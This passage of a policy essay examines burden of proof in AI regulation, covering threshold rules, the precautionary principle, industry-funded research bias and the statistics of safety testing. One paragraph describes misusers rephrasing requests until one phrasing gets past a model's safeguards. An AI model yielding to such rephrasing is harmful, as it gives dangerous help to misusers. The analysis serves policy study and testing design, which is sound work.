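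Nobody in 1925 could have justified choosing 10% over 2% or 40%, so the calculation would not have settled the argument. But it would have shown that the first things to find out were how much alcohol distillers could supply and how much lead people in cities were taking in.

### Irreversible harm and the value of waiting

The threshold rule treats the decision as final, but a regulator can often wait and learn more. Economists call the benefit of keeping a choice open "option value."

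If the model that might do $10 billion of damage has a 20% chance of being dangerous, releasing it has an expected loss of $2 billion and blocking it for good has an expected loss of $3.2 billion, so the rule favours release. Now suppose the regulator can hold the model for six months, at a cost of $500 million, while a laboratory finds out whether it is dangerous. The regulator then makes the right decision either way, so the expected loss is $500 million, which is lower than for either of the original choices.

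If nobody runs any tests, the regulator faces the same decision six months later with the same evidence. Releasing the model at that point brings the expected loss to $2.5 billion, more than releasing it on the first day. Waiting has option value only if someone is gathering evidence in the meantime. Even imperfect tests can make the delay worthwhile. If they never flag a safe model, they only need to catch more than one in four dangerous ones.

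Option value, the value of keeping a choice open, is larger when a mistake cannot be undone. A company can withdraw a model that it runs on its own servers, but nobody can recall a model once people have downloaded its weights, the numbers that training produced. If a company can reverse a release, a small release with close monitoring also keeps the choice open and may reveal things that laboratory tests would miss. Delay can also cause irreversible harm, as when a patient dies before a useful drug is approved.

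After 1926, the US government dropped the follow-up study of leaded petrol that its experts had asked for, so the country lost most of the benefit of being able to change its policy as new evidence came in.

### Who bears each loss

The rule counts everyone's losses, but whoever makes the decision may bear only some of them. Suppose the developer of the same model would lose the full $4 billion from a block, but would have to pay only $1 billion of the $10 billion in damage. Its threshold would then be 80%, compared with 29% for society as a whole. The developer could estimate the danger honestly and still release a model that should be blocked. This is a reason to give the decision to someone else, or to make the developer pay for more of the damage.

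Adding up losses also hides who bears them. Leaded petrol saved drivers about a cent a gallon, while some of the harm fell on children too young to drive. A legislator who thinks it is worse to impose a risk on people who gain nothing from it can give those people's losses more weight, which lowers the threshold.

### The precautionary principle

In its weak form, the precautionary principle means only that scientific uncertainty is no excuse for delay. Almost anyone could accept that, but it doesn't tell a regulator when to act. Druzin and colleagues go further and argue that the principle has become a general principle of international law. Together with the human right to life, they argue, it obliges states to reduce the risk of human extinction from AI even though scientists disagree about its size.

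The strong form of the precautionary principle shifts the burden of proof to the supporters of an activity that might do serious harm, who must show that it is safe before it goes ahead. An Independent Institute paper lists this shift as one of the principle's four usual components, along with preventive action under uncertainty, a search for alternatives and more public participation in decisions.

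In *Laws of Fear* (2005), the legal scholar Cass Sunstein objects that the strong form of the precautionary principle forbids every option, because regulation and inaction both carry risks. In the late 1970s, scientists found that nitrites, which manufacturers used to preserve meat, could form cancer-causing compounds in the body. But nitrites also prevent botulism, which is often fatal. A regulator who had to avoid any serious risk could neither allow nitrites nor ban them. Sunstein thinks the principle seems to give guidance only because people notice some of the risks and overlook others.

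One reply is that the principle applies only to new activities, so we should keep to the status quo when both options carry risk. This gives an answer, but it assumes that the status quo is acceptably safe, and people with untreated diseases might disagree. Another reply limits the strong form of the principle to catastrophes, and Sunstein himself accepts a version of this. That works well when only one option could end in catastrophe, but some opponents of AI restrictions believe that restrictions would make a catastrophe more likely.

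The nitrite case suggests a better reply. In 1978 the US Department of Agriculture ordered meat producers to use less nitrite and to add vitamin C or a similar compound, which blocks the dangerous reaction. Within a year after monitoring began, nearly all bacon had no measurable amounts of the cancer-causing compounds, and the protection against botulism remained. Sunstein's objection is right about a rule that limits the regulator to two options and forbids any risk. It has less force against a rule that requires the regulator to look for a third option, though there won't always be one.

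### Counting false alarms

Critics of precaution often say that it leads governments to regulate many harmless things. Steffen Foss Hansen and Joel Tickner tested this claim in a 2013 chapter for the European Environment Agency, which built on the 2007 paper *Categorizing Mistaken False Positives in Regulation of Human and Environmental Health*, by Hansen, Krayer von Krauss and Tickner. They found 88 alleged false alarms by searching the literature and interviewing experts from industry, universities, campaign groups and think tanks. They counted a false alarm as genuine only if a government had acted against a suspected risk and later evidence gave at least "high confidence" (67% or more) that the risk was not there. For each case, they looked first at reviews by international scientific bodies, then at national reviews, then at journal articles.

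Hansen and Tickner, in *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, report that only four of the 88 cases were false alarms. About a third were real risks, and in another third the evidence was unsettled. Most of the rest were scares that no regulator had acted on, cases where critics had looked at only one of several dangers, or trade-offs like the one over nitrites. The four were a warning label on the sweetener saccharin, American reluctance to allow food irradiation, extra maize planted in 1971 against a crop disease that did not return, and a mass vaccination against swine flu in 1976.

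The risk analyst Louis Anthony Cox argues in *Regulatory False Positives* (2007) that the original study's result reflects its method, because it called risks "real" on weak grounds, for example by treating regulators' deliberately cautious assumptions as true values. The Scientific Alliance, in a critique on the Cambridge Network website, objects that the study relied on its authors' own judgment of what deserved "high confidence" and did not count scares that led to no regulation, however much damage they did. Its example is the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine, whose safety it says the study left open. That claim seems mistaken, because the chapter's text classes the vaccine as a scare on which no regulator acted and reports that large studies found no link with autism.

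The study also puts the burden of proof on anyone who alleges a false alarm. It counts an unsettled case as "not a false alarm", and cases can stay unsettled for a very long time. Hansen and Tickner mention that the international agency that classifies causes of cancer had put only one substance in its "probably not carcinogenic" category. The total of four false alarms is therefore closer to a minimum than to an estimate. Four out of 88 is also not a rate for precautionary rules in general, because the study started from complaints about regulation rather than from a list of regulations.

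Even a reliable count would not show whether the regulators chose well. Anyone who restricts products at a 10% chance of harm should expect to be wrong about most of the ones near that threshold, just as the emergency room is. In the swine flu case, for example, twelve soldiers at a base in New Jersey fell ill with a new strain that resembled the one behind the 1918 pandemic, and one of them died. President Gerald Ford committed $135 million to vaccinate the whole country. The epidemic never came, and the vaccination campaign caused some deaths.

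The pandemics of 1957 and 1968 had cost the United States $7 billion and $3.9 billion. If vaccination would prevent a loss of that size, spending $135 million on it made sense as long as the chance of an epidemic was above about 2% to 3.5%. Officials had reason to put the chance higher, because every previous new flu strain had caused a major epidemic. The decision was sound financially, but this calculation leaves out the harm done by the vaccine. One government adviser suggested making the vaccine and storing it until there was a clearer sign of an epidemic, which would have kept much of the value of being able to decide later. The head of the Center for Disease Control feared that too many people would fall ill before the doses reached them.

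### The dispute over "evidence-based" AI policy

In 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, a bill aimed at preventing catastrophic harm from frontier AI models. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it that September, saying AI rules had to rest on empirical evidence. The bill's supporters and critics spent months arguing about what "evidence-based" policy means. Much of the disagreement is about the size of p, H and C, though hardly anyone described it in those terms.

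In *A Path for Science- and Evidence-based AI Policy* (2024), Bommasani, Arora and colleagues ask for strong evidence of risk before governments adopt "highly committal" policy. They fear that major laws passed without a clear understanding of the risks could do more harm than good. In the rule's terms, they are saying that C is large for such laws. That is a good reason to be careful about blocking releases, but the threshold depends on C relative to H. A restriction that costs $4 billion is justified at a 29% chance of danger if the possible damage is $10 billion, and at a 4% chance if it is $100 billion. Bommasani and colleagues also don't say which policies are highly committal or how strong the evidence must be, so a legislator could not apply their standard as it stands.

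Martin Casado, a partner at the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, gives more weight to H. In *Base AI Policy on Evidence, Not Existential Angst* (2024), he argues that governments should depart from existing law only once they understand AI's marginal risk, meaning the risk it adds to that of existing computer systems. He points out that many people called OpenAI's early model GPT-2 too dangerous to release, and that companies have since run far more powerful models for years with little effect on security threats. Fortune (2024) quotes him as saying that a venture capitalist clearly has a bias and should have a voice in the debate but not drive it.

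Casado is right that only the added risk should count towards H. But he also makes critics show that risk first, with existing rules as the default, and this doesn't follow from the idea of marginal risk. A legislator could equally ask the developer to measure the marginal risk before release. GPT-2's harmless record is also weak evidence about models with abilities it lacked, such as those released in 2025 with extra safeguards against biological misuse.

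The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024) that p can't be estimated reliably enough to guide policy. A forecaster can base a probability on similar past events, as car insurers do, or on a reliable model, as people do for asteroid impacts. Narayanan and Kapoor find neither for human extinction caused by AI, so they consider the published numbers guesses. In a 2022 forecasting tournament, AI experts gave a median estimate of 3% for extinction by 2100, while people with a record of good forecasting gave 0.38%. Track records can't settle who is right, because Narayanan and Kapoor calculate that, under one common scoring method, it would take about a hundred million forecasts to tell a perfect forecaster from one who never gives a probability below 1%. They add that a government should not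 limit people's freedom on the basis of beliefs that reasonable people can reject, so those who want restrictions must justify their numbers.

This is a strong argument against a costly measure whose justification depends on one number. It is weaker against cheap measures, because an unreliable p matters only when the credible estimates fall on both sides of the threshold. A measure with a threshold of 0.1% passes on either group's median. One with a threshold of 1% passes on the AI experts' median but fails on the forecasters', so Narayanan and Kapoor's doubts matter there. A government that leaves AI unrestricted is also acting on a view about p, even if it never states that view. One reader replied under the essay that uncertainty also weakens the case against restrictions. If nobody can estimate the risk, it is hard to see how Narayanan and Kapoor can be confident that restrictions would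 probably increase it.

Price instead puts the burden on those who dismiss the threat. He wants them to be extremely sure, because dismissing a real threat to everyone would do so much harm. He suggests a crude upper limit on acceptable risk, the risk of commercial flying, which he puts at about one serious accident in ten million flights. His argument is a good reason to investigate the threat, which takes few resources, but it cannot by itself justify a ban because it leaves out C. If H is large enough, the threshold falls almost to zero, and the rule would support nearly any restriction on the slightest suspicion. Narayanan and Kapoor compare this to Pascal's wager, the argument that even a tiny chance of eternal punishment is reason enough to believe in God.

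### Process rules and substantive rules

Casper and colleagues reply to the evidence-first camp by dividing regulation into two kinds. Substantive regulation limits what developers may do with their systems, much as a food regulator might ban an ingredient. Process regulation limits how developers work, like a duty to print nutrition facts on the packet. They accept that limited scientific understanding can be a fair reason to postpone substantive regulation, but they think it is a reason to go ahead with process regulation. They list fifteen process measures, including registration of frontier models, risk assessment reports, whistleblower protection and prompt reporting of serious incidents.

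The threshold rule supports the distinction for two reasons. Process rules usually have a small C, so they can be worth adopting even when p is low. They also produce the evidence that makes waiting worthwhile. A government that postpones both kinds of rule until it knows more may still know very little a few years later.

Casper and colleagues understate the burden of process rules. They call the downside of registration "practically negligible" compared with the long list of large-scale risks from AI. They should compare it with the harm that registration would prevent, which could be small if nobody in government has the time or skill to use the register. James Broughel, an economist at the free-market Competitive Enterprise Institute, warns that licensing would hurt smaller firms most, and that even disclosure rules can be a heavy burden if they bring intrusive audits or expose trade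 secrets. An outside audit that delays a release for six months is about as burdensome as a six-month ban.

In *Rules for Robots*, Broughel also wants regulators to first show that a problem exists and is severe or systemic. That is sensible for costly rules, but requiring it for every rule can become circular, because the evidence of a problem may be in the developer's files and the regulator may need a rule to see it.

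By July 2025, all seventeen signatories of the 2024 statement and three new co-authors had moved much closer to Casper's position. They recommended that governments encourage testing before release, protect outside researchers, and require major AI companies to reveal more about their safety practices, especially to the public. They also acknowledged that industries had sometimes used calls for evidence to justify inaction. They did not repeat the demand about highly committal policy.

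Narayanan and Kapoor also shifted their emphasis in a 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute. They still reject cost-benefit calculations for AI catastrophe and oppose licences for building powerful models, but they now treat reducing uncertainty as a policy goal in its own right. They support incident reporting, whistleblower protection and transparency duties for developers of high-stakes systems because they think these would help however AI turns out.

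Casado's side has changed its position less. In *To Regulate AI Effectively, Focus on How It's Used*, which introduces a later conversation with Casado, a16z still asks that any new law clearly define the marginal risk it addresses.

The main remaining disagreement is over costly measures such as licences and blocked releases, where the decision can depend on whether the probability of harm is 1% or 20%. In 2024 Bommasani and colleagues suggested a way to cooperate without agreeing on the probability. Researchers and officials would agree in advance how to respond to particular findings, such as a specific dangerous capability. Someone who thinks the finding will never come can accept the plan as easily as someone who expects it next year. Robert Kehoe made a similar commitment about leaded petrol, but he didn't specify a finding, and nobody was required to look for one.

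## Check who pays for the evidence and who holds it

An agreement about how to respond to a dangerous finding does little good if nobody looks for the danger, or if only the company looks. If developers must supply the evidence, they also get to choose the tests, and they have the most to lose from a bad result. Kehoe's laboratory worked that way for decades, and its results misled people without anyone having to fake data.

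### How an accurate study can mislead

A sponsor can shape the evidence from the start by choosing which question to fund. Coca-Cola has funded extensive research on the link between inactivity and obesity. The research may be sound, but it draws attention away from sugar. Bak-Coleman, O'Connor and colleagues (2025) call this tactic "industrial distraction" in *The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research*. In *Activity of the Tobacco Industry in Research and Scientific Literature*, Braun, Klingelhöfer and colleagues (2024) found that research tobacco companies funded or took part in was mostly about chemistry, toxicology, pharmacology and farming, and much less often about health.

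Companies can also choose comparisons and doses that suit them, according to Sismondo (2021) in *Epistemic Corruption, the Pharmaceutical Industry, and the Body of Medical Science*. A new drug looks more effective beside a good rival given at too low a dose, and gentler beside a rival given at too high a dose. The tobacco company R. J. Reynolds helped design a study of second-hand smoke in sixteen American cities. The researchers combined data from workplaces that restricted smoking with data from workplaces that did not, which helped the industry claim that exposure at work was low compared with exposure at home. According to *The Tobacco Industry’s Role in the 16 Cities Study*, the same data, presented differently, show significant exposure at work.

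A short study can miss a delayed harm. Nearly everyone already uses social media, so experimenters usually ask volunteers to give it up for a few weeks. If years of use make people depressed, a few weeks away may not cure them, in which case the experiment will show little effect even if the harm is large.

A company can also choose how strictly to test its results. Researchers commonly call a result significant if luck alone would produce one that large less than 5% of the time. Bak-Coleman and colleagues report that Meta used a looser 10% threshold in a study of Facebook's benefits for well-being. When Meta's researchers and their academic partners studied whether the platform had affected the 2020 US election, they used a stricter test that accounted for the number of comparisons they were making. Leaving the platform appeared to reduce votes for Donald Trump by 2.6%. Before the correction,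 the figure for that result was 1.5%, which passes the usual 5% test. After it, the figure was 7.6%, which fails that test but would have passed the 10% threshold used for well-being. Correcting for many comparisons is good practice, and different teams may have had different habits. But it is a problem if a company tests for harms more strictly than it tests for benefits.

Finally, someone decides which results to publish. Sismondo cites a 2008 study by Erick Turner and colleagues, who compared 74 antidepressant trials in the files of the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) with what journals had published. The FDA considered 38 of the trials positive, and 37 of those were published. Of the other 36 trials, 22 were never published, 11 were published in a form that made them look positive, and three were published as failures. A doctor who read all 51 published trials would have seen 48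 that looked positive.

### How large the effect is

The best measurement comes from medicine. Cochrane's *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* (2017) combined 75 papers that compared company-sponsored studies of drugs or medical devices with other studies. Sponsored studies were 1.27 times as likely to find that the product worked (95% confidence interval 1.17 to 1.37) and 1.34 times as likely to reach a favourable overall conclusion. If 50 of every 100 other studies found that a product worked, about 64 of every 100 sponsored studies would.

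The usual quality checks would not have caught this. The sponsored studies were as good as the others at assigning patients to groups and following them up, and better at keeping doctors and patients from knowing who got which treatment.

The figure most relevant to a safety rule is also the least certain. It comes from the only four papers that compared findings about harm. Sponsored studies were 1.37 times as likely to report favourable findings about harm, but the confidence interval runs from 0.64 to 2.93, so the reviewers could not tell whether sponsorship made any difference.

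Sismondo concludes that company money biases results, though two other explanations probably account for part of the gap. A company may pay for trials mainly when it expects the drug to work, whereas a public agency may prefer unanswered questions. Companies can also afford larger and better-run trials, which are more likely to detect a real benefit. But neither explains why sponsored studies' conclusions matched their results less often than other studies' did (a ratio of 0.83), or why, in a comparison described in *Negative pressure wound therapy*, industry-supported reviews reached more favourable conclusions than Cochrane's reviews of the same drugs.

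Some studies have found no effect. *Association of industry sponsorship and positive outcome in randomised controlled trials* lists 11 studies of surgery, of which five found a link with sponsorship and six did not. A review of 67 trials of infant formula with added bacteria or fibre, *Association between funding source, methodological quality and research outcomes*, also found no significant link. In that review, 32 of the 40 industry-sponsored trials reached a positive conclusion, compared with seven of the 11 with other funding. The ratio of those two rates is 1.26, almost exactly Cochrane's figure, but the review was too small to distinguish an effect of that size from chance.

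The gap can be much wider when an industry is defending a product that is already on sale. *Why Review Articles on the Health Effects of Passive Smoking Reach Different Conclusions* (Barnes and Bero, 1998) examined 106 reviews published between 1980 and 1995. Of the 31 whose authors had tobacco industry ties, 29 concluded that passive smoking was harmless, compared with 10 of the other 75. BMJ's *Links to Tobacco Industry Influences Review Conclusions* reported that authors with industry ties were "88 times more likely" to reach that conclusion. That figure is an odds ratio, and the difference in probability, 94% against 13%, is about sevenfold. All the reviews addressed the same question, so the gap can't be explained by industry picking better products. It could still reflect companies seeking out scientists who already doubted the danger.

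### Bisphenol A

Bisphenol A is a chemical in some plastics and can linings that acts like the hormone oestrogen. A 2004 review funded by the American Plastics Council called the evidence of harm at low doses very weak. Vom Saal and Hughes (2006), in *Bisphenol A*, object that the review covered only 19 of the many available studies. In their own count, published in 2005, 94 of 104 government-funded animal studies found significant effects at low doses, and none of the 11 industry-funded studies did.

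*Why Public Health Agencies Cannot Depend on Good Laboratory Practices* (Myers, vom Saal and colleagues, 2008) traces part of the split to the design of the industry studies. One used a strain of rat that responds to a synthetic oestrogen only at more than 100 times the dose in a contraceptive pill. Two others included a positive control, a group of animals given a drug known to act like oestrogen, to check that the experiment could detect such effects. The drug had no effect in either study, which suggests that the experiments could not have detected an effect of bisphenol A. American and European regulators still relied heavily on industry studies because the studies followed Good Laboratory Practice, a set of rules mainly about keeping records. The United States had introduced those rules after a large testing company falsified data, and they help prevent fraud, but they don't require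 researchers to use animals sensitive enough to show an effect.

Frederick vom Saal was a leading researcher on one side of this dispute, and university laboratories have a bias too, because studies that find an effect are easier to publish. A later US government programme did not settle the dispute. *What Does CLARITY-BPA Mean for Canadians?* reports that the programme found harm at doses well below the European limit of the time, but the FDA read the programme's main study as reassuring. In *Controversy on health-based guidance values for bisphenol A* (2024), Leist, Buettner and colleagues were still debating which studies should count.

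A regulator could at least refuse any study whose positive control failed. The 1926 study of leaded petrol used 61 plant workers as such a control. An AI regulator could ask a developer to show that its test detects the dangerous ability in a model already known to have it.

### Doubt as a strategy

The makers of bisphenol A needed studies that reassured regulators. When critics carry the burden of persuasion, a company only needs to create doubt. An executive at the tobacco company Brown & Williamson wrote "Doubt is our product" in 1969.

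Even a small study can be used to raise doubt. In 1986 researchers reported that non-smokers married to smokers had about 1.1 times the usual risk of lung cancer. They had data on only 47 married non-smokers with the disease, so the true figure could have been anywhere from half the usual risk to more than double. *The Times* ran the headline "passive smoking: no significant danger" and told readers that the study involved over 12,000 people. *Passive smoking* (Peto and Doll, 1986) describes how quickly the industry's Tobacco Advisory Council used the report.

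Another method is to obtain the data from a damaging study and reanalyse them. Michaels (2020) points out in *Science for Sale* that an analyst who knows how the data are distributed can often make a link between a chemical and a disease disappear, but can seldom create one where there was none. Michaels, a former head of the US workplace safety agency, accepts that scientists may legitimately try to disprove each other's results.

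Companies can also fill a public consultation with their own material. *‘It will harm business and increase illicit trade’* examined 74 pieces of evidence that tobacco companies cited when the British government was considering standardised cigarette packs. Of the 42 pieces about packaging, 32 had financial links to the industry, compared with only three of the 32 on other subjects.

### When silence is bad news

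One argument in economics is that companies will reveal bad results even if no law requires it. Suppose a test gives every AI model a safety score from 0 to 100, all scores are equally common, and everyone knows that every developer has run the test. A developer with a score of 90 publishes it. Customers then assume that the silent developers did worse, so the one with 70 publishes too, and then the one with 50. In the end, only developers with the worst scores have any reason to keep quiet, and customers treat silence as a score near zero. Milgrom (2008) discusses this kind of persuasion in *What the Seller Won't Tell You*.

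People are less suspicious of silence than the theory requires. *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2021) describes a laboratory game in which players with private information disclosed good news and withheld bad news. Many of the players on the other side did not infer that silence meant bad news unless they got repeated feedback.

The theory also fails if outsiders don't know who has run the test. The economist Ronald Dye worked out this case in 1985. Suppose only half of the developers have tested their models, and nobody outside can tell which half. The untested models have an average score of 50. Let t be the score that customers assume when a developer is silent. A developer who has tested and scored below t will say nothing, so for the customers to be right on average, t must equal the average score of everyone who is silent:

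t = (½ × 50 + ½ × t/100 × t/2) ÷ (½ + ½ × t/100)

This gives a t of about 41. A developer whose model scored 5 can keep quiet, and customers will treat the model as if it had scored about 41. If 90% of developers have run the test, t falls to 24, and if all of them have, it falls to zero. A rule that only required developers to say which tests they had run would therefore put a lot of pressure on them to publish the results.

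Bak-Coleman and colleagues give the example of a paper by Facebook employees, which reported a large fall in hate speech after the company banned several key accounts. Outsiders cannot tell whether the bans were the first thing the company tried or only the first that seemed to work.

### When it pays not to test

In Dye's model, a free test can never hurt a company, because the company can hide a bad result. In practice, companies can't always hide bad results, because people who sue can often obtain their internal research. The legal scholar Wendy Wagner argues in *Choosing Ignorance in the Manufacture of Toxic Products* (1997) that this makes ignorance the rational choice. She explains that people who sue over a delayed illness must produce scientific evidence that the product caused it, and that such evidence usually doesn't exist if the maker has done no research. She reports that more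 than 80% of chemicals on the market had no toxicity research.

Suppose a company thinks there is a 20% chance that its product causes a slow disease. A clean result would bring in an extra $20 million of sales, and a bad one would cost $500 million in lawsuits. Testing then has an expected value of minus $84 million, before the cost of the test. Now suppose the company is not allowed to sell the product until it has been tested, and a safe product would earn $300 million. Testing then has an expected value of $240 million, because a bad result only means the company never starts selling.

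Regulation, like lawsuits, can discourage testing. Wagner (2003), in *The "Bad Science" Fiction*, notes that research on a product's harmful effects is as likely to bring a company more regulation as less. A law that requires developers to hand over any safety results they have, but not to run tests, could therefore lead to less testing. Wagner (2004), in *Commons Ignorance*, proposes standard requirements for information, penalties for concealing it and public money for research.

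### Who pays for AI research

Gnewuch (2025) estimates in *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact* that industry funded less than 2% of AI papers in 2015 and more than 11% in 2020. Those papers increasingly cited other industry-funded work. The figures are old for this field, and they leave out other kinds of influence, since companies also employ many researchers directly and university researchers often depend on them for data and computing power. Casper and colleagues note that Google DeepMind, Microsoft and Meta were among the 20 organisations with the most papers at NeurIPS 2023, a leading AI conference. They also found that five of the seventeen signatories of the 2024 statement on evidence-based AI policy, including a vice-president of Meta, had company affiliations that the statement did not list. The website later added a note that some authors had unlisted affiliations,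 without saying what they were.

*The Grey Hoodie Project* (2020), by Mohamed Abdalla and Moustafa Abdalla, compares technology companies with tobacco companies. Casper and colleagues cite its finding that, in a sample from four leading universities, a large majority of computer science professors had at some point taken money from a big technology company or worked for one. The comparison is weaker than it sounds, because even a summer job years ago counts as a tie, and a tie doesn't show that anyone changed a result. Technology companies also have ordinary reasons to fund computer science, such as finding people to hire. And while tobacco companies spent decades denying that smoking kills, some of the loudest warnings about AI come from people who run AI companies. Still, the comparison doesn't depend on bad motives, because a company can bias a whole field by funding only researchers it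 likes, even if each of them works honestly.

*Industry Influence in High-Profile Social Media Research* (Bak-Coleman, West and colleagues, 2026) examined 295 papers in *Science*, *Nature*, *PNAS* and related journals for authors who had recently received money from Meta, X, Google or Microsoft, worked for one of them or collaborated with its staff.

| Measure | Share |
|---|---|
| Papers with a recent industry tie | 49% |
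| Papers in which a reader could find any tie | 20% |
| Papers with a tie, among those declaring no competing interests | 42% |
| Authors with a tie | 21% |
| Academic editors with a tie | 34% |

Papers about how people share misinformation had more industry ties than average, and papers about how the platforms work had fewer. This is consistent with "industrial distraction", but the data cannot show whether companies changed what researchers studied or supported people who were already studying those topics. The team also did not test whether papers with ties reached conclusions more favorable to the companies. The true share of ties is probably higher, because when the team checked editors' CVs, it found that public records had revealed only 14% of the years in which a company had funded them.

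Nobody seems to have made a comparison like Cochrane's for AI safety tests. Making one would be difficult because developers run many of the important tests themselves and few outsiders have enough access to repeat them.

### Opening the evidence to outsiders

Ajeya Cotra, who works at the third-party evaluator METR, thinks people have moved too quickly to the question of who should check companies' safety claims. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026), she argues the claims are too vague for anyone to verify, at least on the risk of humans losing control of AI. She wants companies and outside investigators to produce much more concrete evidence and to publish as much of it as they can.

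She expects this to help in three ways. Companies could copy each other's safety methods, which is hard now because sharing details privately with a competitor is legally and socially awkward. Scientists outside the industry, who have less to gain from moving fast, could help set standards. And readers could judge the evaluators, so a company would gain less by hiring a friendly one.

The last point matters most for a burden of proof, because if an evaluator publishes only a verdict, a regulator has to trust whoever chose the evaluator. Cotra accepts some limits on disclosure. When METR investigated a security incident involving OpenAI and the AI platform Hugging Face, it described its methods but did not publish its prompts or code. Some details of dangerous abilities should also stay secret, and a company that expects full publication may be slower to let investigators in.

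### Remedies and their record

Trial registration deals most directly with hidden tests. Before a trial starts, researchers list it in a public register with the outcome they intend to measure, so outsiders can notice if the result never appears. In 2015, Robert Kaplan and Veronica Irvin reviewed 55 large trials funded by the US government's heart and lung institute. Of the 30 published before 2000, when registration became standard, 17 found a significant benefit. Of the 25 published afterwards, two did. Other things changed over those years, but a drop that large suggests researchers had been picking outcomes after seeing the data. Registration doesn't prevent a company from using an insensitive rat, or from trying out designs in private before registering the one it likes. AI developers run too many informal tests to register them all, but they could register the ones they intend to use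 in a release decision.

Pooled funding works if the people who pay don't choose the research. Since 1980 the US government and car makers have shared the cost of the Health Effects Institute, which studies air pollution. When industry attacked a Harvard study that linked fine particles to early death, the institute had independent scientists reanalyse the data, and in 2000 they confirmed the main result. Tobacco companies also pooled money for research from 1954, but their lawyers and executives helped decide how it was spent.

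The best evidence for assigning evaluators comes from the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories used to choose and pay their own pollution auditors. In a two-year experiment that Esther Duflo and colleagues published in 2013, some factories instead got a randomly assigned auditor, who received a fixed fee from a central fund and knew that someone might repeat the measurements. Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of factories broke the limit for particles in smoke, when 59% actually did. The randomly assigned auditors were 80% less likely to pass a factory that should have failed, and the factories cut their pollution. The experiment changed several things together, so it can't show how much random assignment would achieve alone. AI would also need a larger supply of qualified evaluators before anyone could assign them at random.

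Access to data lets outsiders find choices like the one in the sixteen cities study, but it is still rare. *Industry Involvement and Transparency in the Most Cited Clinical Trials, 2019-2022* found that only five of 409 industry-funded trials made their data available. Access can also be one-sided. A 1998 American law, which Wagner criticises, opened the data behind federally funded studies but not privately funded ones, so a company can reanalyse a federally funded study that finds harm while keeping the data from its own studies closed.

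Whistleblowers have revealed things that no disclosure rule covered, including Meta's research on Instagram and teenagers' mental health, which Frances Haugen leaked in 2021. Rewards seem to matter as well as protection. In a 2010 study of frauds at large American companies, Alexander Dyck, Adair Morse and Luigi Zingales found that employees exposed 41% of frauds in health care, where the law often pays whistleblowers a share of the money recovered, and 14% elsewhere. But whistleblowers can reveal only what somebody inside the company knows. Four Meta employees have alleged that company lawyers advised researchers not to collect sensitive data, such as data on children using its virtual reality headsets. Meta has said that any deletion of such data was to protect children's privacy. Only a duty to test would produce evidence that nobody has collected.

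## Work out what testing can show

A developer may run every test a regulator asks for and publish all the results, yet still be unable to show whether a model is safe. Some harms are too rare or too small for a test of ordinary size to detect. When testing can't settle the question, whoever carries the burden of persuasion will lose, however honest their work. Legislators should therefore calculate how much evidence anyone could produce before they demand it.

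### Rare failures

Suppose a chatbot very occasionally recommends a fatal dose of a medicine. Its developer runs 3,000 tests and sees no such failure. If the true failure rate is p and the tests are independent, the chance of n clean tests in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. That chance falls to 5% when p × n is about 3, so the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is

p ≈ 3 ÷ n

After 3,000 tests without a failure, the upper bound on the failure rate is one in 1,000 uses. At any higher rate, the developer would have had at least a 95% chance of seeing a failure. But if people use the chatbot 100 million times a day, a rate of one in 1,000 means 100,000 dangerous answers daily. The real number might also be zero, and the developer can't tell which from these tests.

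| Clean tests | 95% upper bound on the failure rate | Failures a day the tests cannot rule out |
|---|---|---|
| 3,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 100,000 |
| 300,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 1,000 |
| 300 million | 1 in 100 million | 1 |

A chatbot that fails once in 100,000 uses would get through 3,000 tests without a failure 97% of the time. The number of tests in the last row of the table is more than most kinds of test can manage before release, but it equals three days of ordinary use. For rare failures, careful monitoring after a small release can therefore produce far more evidence than testing before release, as long as somebody notices the failures.

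The formula also assumes that each test is a fresh random draw from the ways people will use the model. Testers often write a few dozen scenarios and then vary the wording. If 3,000 tests come from 30 scenarios, and the model responds the same way to every version of a scenario, the developer effectively has 30 tests and an upper bound of 10%. Retraining the model causes a similar problem, because the earlier clean results came from the previous version.

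The assumption that requests are picked at random fails for deliberate misuse, because a criminal who wants a model's help keeps rephrasing a request until one version works. If one phrasing in 10,000 gets past the safeguards, someone who tries 10,000 has a 63% chance of succeeding, and can then post the successful phrasing online.

### Small average effects

Counting failures cannot detect a harm that affects everyone slightly, such as a small loss of attention or reasoning skill. Researchers have to compare the average for people who use the product with the average for people who don't, and the two groups will differ somewhat by chance.

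Let σ be the standard deviation, which measures how much individuals vary, and δ the true difference between the groups. With n people in each group, the standard error, or typical size of the luck, is σ√(2/n). An observed difference has to exceed about two standard errors to pass the usual 5% test. To have an 80% chance of that happening, which is the usual target for a study's "power", the true difference must be about 2.8 standard errors. Solving for n gives

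n ≈ 16 × (σ ÷ δ)²

IQ scores have a standard deviation of 15 points, so detecting a loss of one point takes about 3,600 people per group. Detecting a loss of half a point takes four times as many.

A loss of one IQ point per child matters when it affects a large population. If a million children with an average IQ of 100 and the usual spread of scores each lost one point, about 3,800 more of them would score below 70, a common cut-off for intellectual disability, and nobody could identify which ones. Assuming the same spread, Needleman's 1979 study of lead in children's milk teeth had only about an even chance of detecting the five-point gap that it found.

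For AI, this arithmetic is a good reason to make developers produce the evidence. A trial of 7,200 pupils would be a major project for a university, but a company with hundreds of millions of users could recruit that many people quickly. The company would still have to wait for the results. If heavy chatbot use at age twelve weakens people's reasoning at twenty-two, a trial would need ten years to show it. A huge sample also doesn't make up for a bad comparison, because pupils who choose to use chatbots differ from those who don't, however many of them are studied.

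### "No significant difference"

Suppose a developer gives a chatbot to 100 pupils, compares them with 100 others a year later and finds exactly the same average IQ. The developer can truthfully report no significant difference, but the 95% confidence interval runs from a loss of about four points to a gain of about four. The study therefore can't rule out a loss as large as the 2.6 points that Michael McFarland's team estimated the average American lost to leaded petrol. With 3,600 pupils in each group, the same finding would have an interval of about 0.7 points either way, which would be real evidence that the chatbot does not lower average IQ by a whole point.

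A law that let a product through whenever studies found "no significant harm" would reward developers for running small studies, because small studies are less likely to detect harm. A better rule would set the largest harm the regulator will tolerate and require the whole confidence interval for the estimated harm to lie below it, as some drug trials do. Developers would then want larger studies, because these narrow the interval. Showing that a harmless product lowers IQ by less than one point takes about as many people as detecting a one-point loss.

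### A trial with beginners in biology

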